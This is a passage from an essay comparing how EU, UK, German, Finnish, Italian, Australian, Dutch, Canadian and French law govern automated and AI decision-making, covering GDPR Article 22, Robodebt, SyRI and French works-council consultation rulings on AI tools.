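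The recital's last sentence states that where several equally effective automated solutions exist, the company should use the less intrusive one. This may weaken the strict reading even more. The 2017 guidelines call for comparing automation with any other effective method, including a person, but a company that follows the recital could compare only automated solutions with each other.

The Board will probably decide which interpretation prevails, by rewriting the 2017 guidelines. The GDPR gave the Board the task of specifying the criteria for decisions under Article 22 from the start, and the May amendment changes only the cross-reference, so Barczentewicz overstates the complaint that the May text assigns the Board this task. Barczentewicz's concern about accountability is better founded. The EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to one of the Board's opinions because the opinion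 had no binding legal effects, and Meta's appeal is pending. A company that disagrees with the Board's view of "necessary" will usually have to wait for a regulator to act on that view before going to court.

By June the governments were worried about the package as a whole. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the presidency, lists seventeen ways in which the compromise would simplify the GDPR and the cookie rules, and automated decisions are not among them. The note also concedes that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. An assessment could also have estimated how many companies the strict reading of Article 22 holds back and what that costs them.

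The member states' ambassadors were due to consider a draft negotiating mandate on 26 June, but the Council took it off the agenda. Germany and seven other countries had asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a web page by the Czech technology association AAVIT, which welcomes the delay.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl and White both concentrate on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, and neither mentions a change to Article 22. The likeliest explanation is that the spring compromise carried over, with the clause still in the preamble, though neither confirms this.

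The Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. It gave the file jointly to its committees on industry and on civil liberties, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, who has been openly sceptical of the package, leads for the civil liberties committee. Barczentewicz adds that groups further to the right want to go beyond what the Commission proposed.

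In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps were still far apart. Rudl expects the Parliament's position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can't begin before then. The Parliament could ask for the Commission's clause back, accept the recital or remove both. Article 22 and the guidelines on it stay as they are until the two sides agree.

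### Britain drops the test

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the rule that the Council decided to keep. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent on 19 June 2025 and, Rijo reports, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026.

For most personal data, a British company no longer needs an exception to make decisions without a person. It needs only one of the general grounds for using personal data, which for a lender will often be its legitimate interests. That ground has its own necessity test, but the lender has to show only that it needs the data for its purpose, not that it needs to decide without a person. The customer's interests must also not outweigh the lender's.

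The safeguards remain under Article 22C, which requires the company to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The old test also still applies to sensitive data. A company that bases a solely automated decision on such data needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This rule may apply to more companies than expected, because people mention illnesses, trade union posts and church work in their CVs. An employer whose software reads whole CVs may have trouble showing that none of this influenced the ranking.

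Under Article 22D, ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a government could widen or narrow the rules without a new Act. The ICO's guidance on the new Articles is still a draft. Barczentewicz notes that the ICO now has a statutory duty to weigh privacy against innovation, competition and the prevention of crime.

For many people, the two systems differ little in practice. Someone who applies for a small online loan in Leeds or Lyon will probably get an automated answer and can ask for a person to review a refusal. But the lender in Lyon must be able to justify beforehand why no person is involved, and if the justification is bad, the decision is unlawful even if it was correct and nobody complained. The lender in Leeds mainly needs a working complaints procedure. The British rule is cheaper and easier to follow, but it protects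 only people who realise that something went wrong and have the energy to pursue it. Many of the people MiDAS accused in Michigan did not know anything was wrong, because they never saw the questionnaire.

On paper, the necessity test now prevents fewer premature delegations to AI under British law than under EU law. The EU rule may prevent fewer in practice than this suggests, because a company there doesn't submit its argument for necessity to anyone before it starts.

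### Needing a machine and having a good one

The necessity test concerns whether a company needs automation, while premature delegation concerns whether the system is fit to decide. A company can need to automate a decision that its system is unfit to make, or have a system that is fit to decide but that it does not need.

Suppose that 600 of the employer's 30,000 applicants for one job are suitable, and that its software wrongly rejects half of them. The employer fills the job from the other 300 and does not notice the error. Going by the guidelines' example, automation may well have been necessary, even though 300 suitable people lost their chance because of an error that nobody had to measure.

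Suppose a small lender receives twenty applications a day, which its two loan officers can handle reasonably well. It buys a model that predicts repayment better than they do. On the strict reading, the lender probably can't rely on the contract exception, although its customers would get better decisions from the model.

Defenders of the strict reading can answer that quality is already part of the test, because an alternative rules out automation only if that alternative is effective. Automation isn't necessary if people decide better than the software, but people are no longer an effective substitute if the software is much better. This interpretation is the most promising way to turn the necessity test into a test of fitness, and a regulator could adopt it without a new law.

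The necessity test has two problems. First, the guidelines compare methods by whether they achieve "the same goal", and the company sets the goal. The employer's goal was to fill one job, and the bad software achieved it. A regulator would have to insist on a goal that includes the applicants, such as giving every suitable candidate a fair chance at the shortlist. Second, the guidelines require the alternative only to be effective, not as effective as the machine. The two loan officers would probably meet that standard, so the model would fail the test even though it is better. Recital 38 uses the phrase "equally effective", but only for the choice between machines.

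The strict reading also treats a human decision as less intrusive than an automated one, which isn't always true for privacy in the ordinary sense. Some borrowers would rather have a program go through their bank statements than an employee at the local branch who knows their family. A person can listen to an explanation and answer for the result. These are good reasons to involve one, but they have little to do with intrusion.

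The test therefore meets the third of the five conditions, which concerns the quality of the system, only by accident. It does better on timing, because a company needs its exception before it makes its first automated decision. But no authority checks the argument at that point, and the company can keep it to itself until somebody complains. The law is strong on the fifth condition, at least formally, because a regulator can order the company to stop.

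Article 35 of the GDPR is a better place to ask about quality. It requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means that leads to decisions with serious effects. The duty isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove it. The assessment must cover necessity, proportionality and the risks to the people affected, which naturally include the risk of wrong decisions.

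The Council's May text would make these assessments more uniform. Within nine months of the new rules taking effect, the Board would publish one EU-wide list of the activities that require an assessment, replacing the 27 national lists, along with a common template and method. The Board could use the template to make every organisation state how often its system is wrong and how often its staff were wrong, though the text does not require this.

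## Legal authority and written justification in public administration

A public authority has only the powers that the law gives it, so it must establish whether it may let a machine decide before it considers whether automation is necessary. A company, by contrast, may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and Article 22 of the GDPR limits that freedom.

Statutes usually give power to people who hold a particular office. Australia's tax statute, for example, lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on late tax. The Commissioner delegated this power to deputy commissioners, and an officer in a local office could use it in a deputy's name. Each step needs a legal basis, and a person must answer for the decision. A program holds no office, so an agency that uses one needs either a statute that allows the program to decide or an official who actually makes the decision.

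When a statute gives an official a choice, known as discretion, the official must exercise it by considering each case, and may not "fetter" it by deciding cases in advance under a rigid rule. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let a ministry follow a policy so precise that it resembled a rule, as long as officials would still listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that refuses every application below a threshold gives applicants no such opportunity unless the agency also provides a way to reach an official.

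Public bodies usually also have to give people reasons for their decisions. Alberti contrasts public bodies with private firms, which pursue profit and don't have the same duties to be impartial, hear people and explain decisions. People can use the reasons to see what to dispute, and courts can use them to check whether the official considered the right things, but a score of 41 out of 100 isn't enough for either purpose.

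These rules suit some decisions much better than others. If a statute grants a pension to everyone over 65 with forty years of contributions, there is no discretion to fetter, and the reasons can be stated in one line. Having an official retype the figures adds delay and occasional errors. Legal systems therefore tend to let machines make some decisions and not others, but they disagree about which ones.

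### Permission from the legislature

Since 1 January 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue binding decisions without human involvement. The text, in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, requires that a legal provision permit the automation and that the decision involve neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Officials have discretion when they may choose the outcome, such as whether to close a restaurant that broke hygiene rules. They have a margin of assessment when they must apply a term that calls for judgment, such as a candidate's aptitude for a post, and courts will largely accept their view.

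Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, Germany's regional broadcasters may issue broadcasting fee notices fully automatically, but only where the decision leaves no latitude. This is a sensible use, since the law fixes both the fee and who owes it.

Tax and social security, which produce most of the mass decisions, have their own procedural codes with a looser test, under which an authority may fully automate a decision if nothing about the individual case calls for an official. Ludwigs and Velling also describe exceptions in German law to the usual duties to hear the person and give reasons when a decision is automated. The authority must still consider facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss, but this helps only people who know what to report.

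The strength of Section 35a is that lawmakers must approve automation before an agency adopts it, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the program works. Its discretion test also overlooks mistakes of fact. MiDAS made a mistake about whether Kevin Grifka was working in a particular week, a question that involved no discretion. The test also excludes any system that would use discretion better than officials do, however strong the evidence for it.

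Finland has a general permission for automated decisions, so its parliament doesn't have to pass a new law for each kind. According to Finnish Customs, the rules took effect on 1 May 2023, and authorities had until 31 October 2024 to make older systems comply. The rules also provide the legal authorisation that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

According to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, an authority may automate a decision if it needs no case-specific consideration, or if someone handling the case has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could judge whether a claimant had a good excuse for applying late and leave the rest to the program. This test is more flexible than the German rule. It also covers questions of fact, so if an employer and a claimant disagree about why a job ended, someone has to look into it.

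The Finnish rules exclude learning systems. Hirvonen (2023) notes that the government's bill covered only rule-based, fully automated decisions, and the transport agency Traficom confirms that it doesn't use learning AI to make such decisions. Customs doesn't automate penalties.

An authority must also justify its choice in writing. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains that the Centre, which belongs to the justice administration, makes a separate decision for each type of matter it automates and states the grounds for automation and the laws that apply. The Centre tells people when it has decided their case automatically, and they can ask for an administrative review of a refusal. The patent and registration office, PRH, publishes its deployment decisions, so a journalist or a trade union can read why it automated something even if no error has affected them.

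PRH doesn't count a decision as automated under the Act when its system drafts the decision and an officer then handles it. An authority that wants a language model to assess claims could therefore call it a drafting aid and skip the deployment decision. Any protection for claimants would then depend on how carefully the officer reads the draft.

### Italy's teachers

Italy had no national framework for algorithmic decisions by public bodies when Galetta and Pinotti (2023) surveyed the field. The question of how to justify such decisions reached its courts after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and the ministry couldn't give them an intelligible explanation.

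In 2019, one Italian regional administrative court was hostile to algorithmic decision-making in a ruling that Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* calls "anti-technological". That year the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion, in three rulings (nos. 2270, 8472 and 8474) that people sometimes misremember as a ban. It set three conditions. The authority must be able to explain the algorithm so that the person affected and a judge can follow it. The algorithm must not discriminate. The decision may not rest on the algorithm alone, so an official must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.

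Breaching the duty to explain can invalidate a decision. According to Chambers, a court in Naples annulled a measure in November 2022 because the authority had referred only to a "new algorithm" without explaining it. Unlike a fine, an annulment cancels the decision itself, but it comes only after the decision has been made and requires a claimant willing to sue.

In ruling no. 7891 of 2021, Italy's Council of State distinguished traditional algorithms, which apply preset parameters, from AI that continually derives new criteria from data (quoted in Benelli, 2025). The conditions the Council set in 2019 are much harder for a learning system to meet, because a program is easier to explain when a person wrote its rules. Italy has since adopted an AI statute, Law No. 132/2025, which limits AI in public administration to supporting officials and leaves them responsible for the decision. Iorio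 (2026) reads the statute together with the Council's case law and treats human oversight as indispensable. However, an official could still approve everything the system proposes.

### A letter nobody decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer spoke to both men and typed some details into a template. On 8 December the system produced a letter stating that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

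In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that a tax office letter, read naturally, let Pintarich settle his whole debt for a lower sum. The officer responsible for the letter said that he had never decided to cancel any interest, hadn't read the letter before it went out, and couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Two of the judges ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing it. Nobody had reached such a conclusion before the letter was sent, so there had been no decision to cancel the interest.

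Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter that looks like a decision to outsiders when an authorised officer produced it in the ordinary course of the job. He also thought that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers already make decisions in bulk. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare, which Kerr doubted. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused leave to appeal that October, and its commentator found the legal point of little practical help in running a modern tax system.

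Kerr has the better argument about who should bear the risk of an unread template, since only the tax office could have read it first. But the majority's definition could also work against the state. If a decision requires a human conclusion, a demand for money that no official has considered isn't a decision either, unless a statute provides otherwise. This may not help the recipient much, because an appeal usually requires a decision to appeal against.

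A legislature can give computer decisions legal authority by statute. Kerr cited a section of Australia's business names law that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. The section provides the authority that was missing in Pintarich's case, regardless of how well the program works.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada has made written justification a scored procedure. Federal departments must follow the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019 and belongs to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the latest amendments, made on 24 June 2025, which strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

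According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's rights or interests, including one that only summarises a file for the officer. It therefore clearly applies when a caseworker reads only an AI agent's half-page summary, which is a hard case under British and EU law. The directive excludes plain calculations and clear statutory criteria such as a minimum age. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, and systems from before April 2020 that departments haven't significantly changed.

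The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, works like this:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what it is doing to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. It does this when design begins and again before launch, and publishes the final result.
2. The risk points add up to the raw impact score.
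3. If the department has earned at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score.
4. It divides the result by 169. The percentage gives the level.

| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts who must review the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may | None |
| II | 26–50% | The system may | At least one |
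| III | 51–75% | A person must | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must | At least two |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, kept the rule that a person decides at Levels III and IV, the top two. The line between Levels II and III is therefore the important one. A Level III system also needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

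Suppose a department wants software to decide whether to stop someone's disability benefit. The points below are invented, but each is possible under the current tool.

| Risk area | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 55 | 26 |
| **Total** | **169** | **98** |

The raw score is 98 ÷ 169, or 58 percent, which is Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points by consulting widely, keeping good records and setting up an appeals process, its score drops to 98 × 0.85 = 83.3, or 49.3 percent of 169. That is Level II, so the software may stop the benefit on its own.

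The deduction has this effect for raw scores from about 87 to 99. A department that takes precautions has reduced the risk and deserves some credit, but good record-keeping doesn't make the software better at recognising who is disabled, and the person who would have caught its mistakes has gone. Oddly, the tool's instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that hasn't looked into a risk gets the same points as one that has ruled it out.

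Two published assessments were scored with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, gave one of its tools 52 risk points, or 41 percent, which made it Level II. The tool had 35 mitigation points, two short of the 37 needed for a deduction, but the deduction wouldn't have changed its level. According to the form, the department may keep the tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that sorts employment insurance work got 30 risk points, or 24 percent. That put it in Level I, three points below Level II, with no outside review.

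Light treatment of low-risk systems limits the burden of the duty, and a triage tool that puts active claims first may well deserve it. The weaknesses are that the department scores itself and that there is no pass mark for accuracy. A person who worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that departments had wanted to know what bar they had to meet, and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to openparliament.ca. The 2024 draft added accuracy to the required pre-launch tests and had departments record each time an official overrules the system, but it didn't require them to compare the system with the officials it replaces.

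The directive is enforced within government. The Treasury Board can discipline a department, but the directive gives a refused applicant no right to have the system switched off.

### The assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most stand-alone high-risk AI systems. Lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health insurance will have to do the same. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other rules for these systems.

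The body has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also say who will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority, which supervises the Act. Where the body has already assessed the effects on personal data under Article 35 of the GDPR, the new assessment supplements the earlier one.

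The question about complaints is the most useful one in Article 27. To answer it honestly in 2013, a Michigan official would have had to explain who would answer the phone. But Article 27 doesn't require the body to explain why it needs an AI system, or to show that the system decides as well as its staff. The body must notify the authority but doesn't need its approval, and the Act leaves the penalties for skipping the assessment to each member state. Ben Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it would require more than Article 27 does. New York State has already repealed its own assessments.

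An agency can meet Article 27 of the EU AI Act by thoughtfully describing a bad system. The argument for the duty is that officials who have to write down who might be harmed will sometimes change their minds. That is plausible, but it depends on officials wanting to know.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The official name changed several times. Everyone else called it Robodebt. It worked as follows:

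1. The software compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that the person had declared to the welfare agency.
2. If the figures didn't match, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs they had left years before.
3. If the person didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.
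4. The department demanded the difference, often with a 10 percent penalty on top.

Before the scheme, an officer examined each mismatch and, if the figures were unclear, used the department's legal powers to ask the employer for pay records. Averaging was a last resort. The department removed the officer's inquiry and left people to prove that they didn't owe the money. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

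Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other thirteen fortnights, correctly declaring no income for them. The software would average her earnings over the year and record A$500 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, she would appear to have been overpaid A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, although she owes nothing. MiDAS made the same mistake with Kevin Grifka's wages.

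The Robodebt debts were unlawful because Australian law sets a benefit according to what a person earns in each fortnight, and an average can't show that. The government had to establish a debt before it could demand payment, and it had no evidence. In November 2019 it conceded this in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund had gone towards a supposed debt, and the Federal Court declared the demand invalid. The demand would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had averaged her income by hand. But automation made the unlawful shortcut cheap enough to use on everybody, with no officer left to notice that the figures made no sense.

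In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully demanded A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle the class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from families who had lost relatives to suicide after debt notices. In July 2023 the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

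Plenty of people could have stopped it. The commission's report reads as a list of missed chances:

- Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. When the proposal reached the cabinet in 2015, the need to change the law had dropped out of it.
- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to the head of the Department of Human Services in 2017. The scheme carried on.
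- Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and since the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, other claimants never heard of them.
- The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported on the scheme in 2017 without challenging its legality. The commission found that the departments had misled the office.
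- A law firm advised in a 2018 draft that the method was unlawful, and the government never asked for a final version. It took an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, in September 2019 to end the scheme.

The duty to have legal authority applied before the scheme started, but nobody both knew about the problem and had the power to stop the scheme. The officials who knew worked for the government, and the tribunal could cancel only one debt at a time. Most people who received a notice assumed that the government had calculated the debt correctly. The department brought staff back into parts of the process after 2017, but they worked with the same averages.

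The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, business rules open to independent experts and a body to audit the systems. The government accepted nearly all of its recommendations at least in principle, and in November 2024 opened a consultation on the framework. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, with a panel that can give guidance on issues that affect many cases, which quite directly addresses the problem Carney ran into. From 10 December 2026, organisations and federal agencies must state in their privacy policies which significant decisions computer programs make or substantially assist. This is only a duty to disclose, and a 2016 privacy policy that mentioned income matching would have warned very few people that the sums were wrong.

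### A system with a statute behind it

A Dutch statute authorised *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), a system for identifying people likely to be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. At the request of a group of public bodies, a central agency combined their files on the residents of a chosen area, under pseudonyms, and ran them through a risk model. The law allowed seventeen categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. The agency then restored the names of the people the model flagged, and analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed the results. Investigators could open a case only after the inspectorate had issued a risk report.

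Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the provisions on SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help, but held that the law failed to strike a fair balance because it gave too little protection against such a broad use of personal data.

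The court's decision rested largely on the system's secrecy. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The judges therefore couldn't check how SyRI worked, or whether it singled out poor and immigrant neighbourhoods, where the authorities had mostly used it. People also didn't learn that the system had flagged them. The state's argument has some merit, since publishing warning signs does help people avoid them. But a government that keeps a model secret has to offer some other safeguard, such as an independent expert who can test it, and the SyRI law had none that satisfied the court.

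SyRI made no final decisions, and people were involved before any penalty was imposed, so rules limited to solely automated decisions might never have applied to it. The court left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied, because its proportionality test didn't depend on the answer. The test also didn't require a victim who had lost money, and most of the claimants were organisations. The case was resolved more quickly and completely than Robodebt, and the government didn't appeal.

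The SyRI judgment creates uncertainty for agencies. The Dutch parliament had approved the system and a public body had followed the rules, but a court struck it down some years later under a test that no official could have applied with much confidence in advance. The judgment also left the government free to try again. In 2024 parliament passed a new law with more safeguards on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents called "Super SyRI".

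## Consulting workers before AI is introduced

The compliance officer Colleen Taylor raised her concerns about Robodebt with the head of her department about two years after the scheme began, and she had no power to delay it. A duty of consultation requires employers to hear from employees before deciding. Most court cases applying this duty to AI come from France, where judges have halted several projects since early 2025.

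### The French rules

In companies with at least 50 employees, Article L. 2312-8 of the French Labour Code requires the employer to consult its works council (CSE) on how it organises and runs the business. This includes measures likely to affect the size of the workforce, the introduction of new technologies, and major changes to health, safety or working conditions, according to French Business Law's translation, *Article L2312-8 of the French Labour Code*. An employer that replaces caseworkers with software could fall under all three.

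A company with several sites may have a council for each site and a central one above them. Only the central council gives an opinion on projects that management decides for the whole company, unless a project needs special measures at particular sites.

Consultation works like this:

1. Before deciding, the employer gives the council precise written information about the project.
2. The council can appoint an outside expert under Article L. 2315-94. If it lacks information, it can ask a judge to make the employer hand it over.
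3. The council gives its opinion within a month, or two months if it has an expert, according to UGGC Avocats' *Employers* (2025). If it misses the deadline, the consultation counts as complete.
4. Until then, the employer may not introduce the technology.
5. The employer decides, and tells the council, with reasons, what it has done about the opinion.

The council's opinion doesn't bind the employer, because the Code lets the council speak for employees but not share in the decision. There is a good case for this, since the employer bears the loss if a project fails, and a council with a veto might use it to protect jobs from tools that do the work better. But it also means the council can't stop a bad tool, even when its objections are right. A German works council can block some systems because the employer needs its consent to introduce them.

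Under Article L. 2312-38, translated in French Business Law's *Article L2312-38 of the French Labour Code*, an employer must fully consult the council before using techniques for monitoring employees, but need only inform it before using tools that help to choose job applicants or automate personnel management. An employer could therefore start using a program that sorts CVs without hearing the council's opinion, unless the program also counts as a new technology under L. 2312-8.

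If the employer skips a consultation, the council can go to the *juge des référés*, who hears urgent cases and can stop an obvious breach of the law. This judge can order the employer to consult, suspend the project in the meantime and set a penalty for each day the employer disobeys. In November 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, confirmed that suspension is an appropriate remedy. Orders in urgent cases are provisional and don't bind other judges, which partly explains why the rulings on AI aren't entirely consistent.

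### The rulings of 2025

In January 2024 a company told its works council (CSE) that it planned to deploy new AI applications. According to the law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the council asked several times to be consulted, and the company replied that it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. But staff were already using the tools, so in November the council asked the court in Nanterre to suspend their use.

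The company argued that it was still testing the tools. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it had given Finovox, which detects forged documents, to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer, and had trained the whole communications department on Synthesia, which generates videos. On 14 February 2025 the court held that this went beyond an experiment to prepare a proposal and was a first implementation, so the company had to stop until the consultation ended.

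The ruling left employers unsure when to consult. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), an employment law journal, discusses whether the consultation should cover the trial itself or come at the end, when the employer can draw on the results. Before a trial, nobody knows how often the tool will be wrong in that office, but by the end managers may have trained a whole department and be reluctant to turn back. French case law already has a sensible answer, since it requires an employer who decides in stages to consult before each one. A company could consult briefly about the trial, then fully about the rollout, when it can share the error rates. It would have to go through the procedure twice, however, and the law firm UGGC Avocats doubts that very short tests need a consultation at all.

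The next case involved Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, two trade magazine publishers in the Infopro Digital group. They had given staff AI tools that polished articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. According to an account by the staff representatives, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, management had argued that generative AI wasn't a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work.

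The court in Créteil disagreed on 15 July 2025. It held that AI was, beyond serious dispute, a new technology and that its use in the press was likely to affect journalists' working conditions. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes this as the first time a judge had expressly classed AI as a new technology. The court suspended the tools until the consultation ended, but let the company's working groups on AI continue. It attached a penalty of €1,000 a day to the order and awarded each council €5,000 in damages.

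Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) decides a dispute over two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions. The Raiponse chatbot answered employees' questions about matters such as leave and pay, and the MedIAGen platform gave them secure access to generative AI. The company had informed its central council about a new version of Raiponse and a wider rollout of MedIAGen, but had refused to consult it on either.

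The judge began with the wording of the law. Until 2018, an employer had to consult only on important technology projects that could affect jobs, skills, pay, training or working conditions. The current Article does not mention importance or any particular effect. The judge concluded that a new technology requires consultation if it is likely to affect workers in some way.

Raiponse did not require a new consultation. The council had given its opinion on the first version in 2022, and according to the judge, the second only added topics and documents. The company had replaced the chatbot's language software with a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and composes its own answers. The council worried that employees might give up rights they had because the chatbot misread the rules. The judge answered that the first version had also been right only about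 85 percent of the time, so the risk was not new.

This is the weakest part of the order. If each of the 1,500 employees with access to the new version asks one question, 85 percent accuracy means 225 wrong answers. The order gives no accuracy figure for the new version. A program that composes its answers can also make errors that the old one couldn't, such as inventing a rule, so this kind of change is a good time to measure errors again. This was more than a routine software update, though an employer can reasonably object to consulting workers on every update.

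MedIAGen did require consultation. About 800 people had been using it since the spring of 2024, and the company had not consulted the council then. The company said the tool only gave employees safer access to tools already on the market, and that they were free not to use it. But the company's documents advertised greater efficiency, and users could build assistants to automate their tasks. The judge gave the company 15 days to open a consultation and suspended the deployment, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. The council had also demanded many documents, including evidence that the tool's answers were reliable. The judge refused this as premature because the consultation had not started.

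### The rulings of 2026

Employees in two business units of CS Group, a French IT company, used software called Whoz to record their skills and produce CVs. Its licence was due to end in November 2025, and management decided to replace Whoz with two programs, Napta and Cornerstone Skills, which the whole company would use. The central council asked for a consultation and an expert. The company answered that Whoz had already used AI and that the replacements did much the same.

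In *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026), the judge largely accepted those facts but ruled for the council. All employees would now use the software, and management had told the council that adoption would be "inevitable". According to the minutes of a September meeting with the council, managers would also use the data to appraise employees annually, assign them to projects and choose their training. Whoz had not been used in individual appraisals. Together, these changes amounted to introducing a new technology that affected working conditions.

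Twelve days later, a Paris judge reached the opposite conclusion about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. A company had offered it to volunteers for a four-month trial. Its CSE appointed an expert, arguing that this was a major change to health, safety or working conditions. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that the judge annulled the appointment for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, the company was running a short trial and had not yet decided on a rollout. Second, the council's fears about lost jobs and more intense work were hypothetical, since the assistant wasn't meant for any particular task or post. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

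On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took the broadest view so far of the duty to consult. A specialist media company had allowed staff to use general tools such as ChatGPT under an IT policy, and had put its own editorial assistant on the intranet to transcribe recordings, correct and rephrase texts, and suggest headlines. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. It made no difference that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative. The assistant was likely to change the nature and volume of their tasks significantly, so the court suspended the use of the tools until the company had consulted the workers' council.

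The Cour de cassation does not appear to have ruled on consultation about AI yet, so the appeal judgment carries the most weight for now. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports a new dispute at RATP, the Paris transport operator, where the union CFE-CGC raised a formal alert on 30 September over the company's alleged failure to consult staff representatives about AI.

### What separates the cases

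| Ruling | Who had the tool | Effect on work | Consultation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
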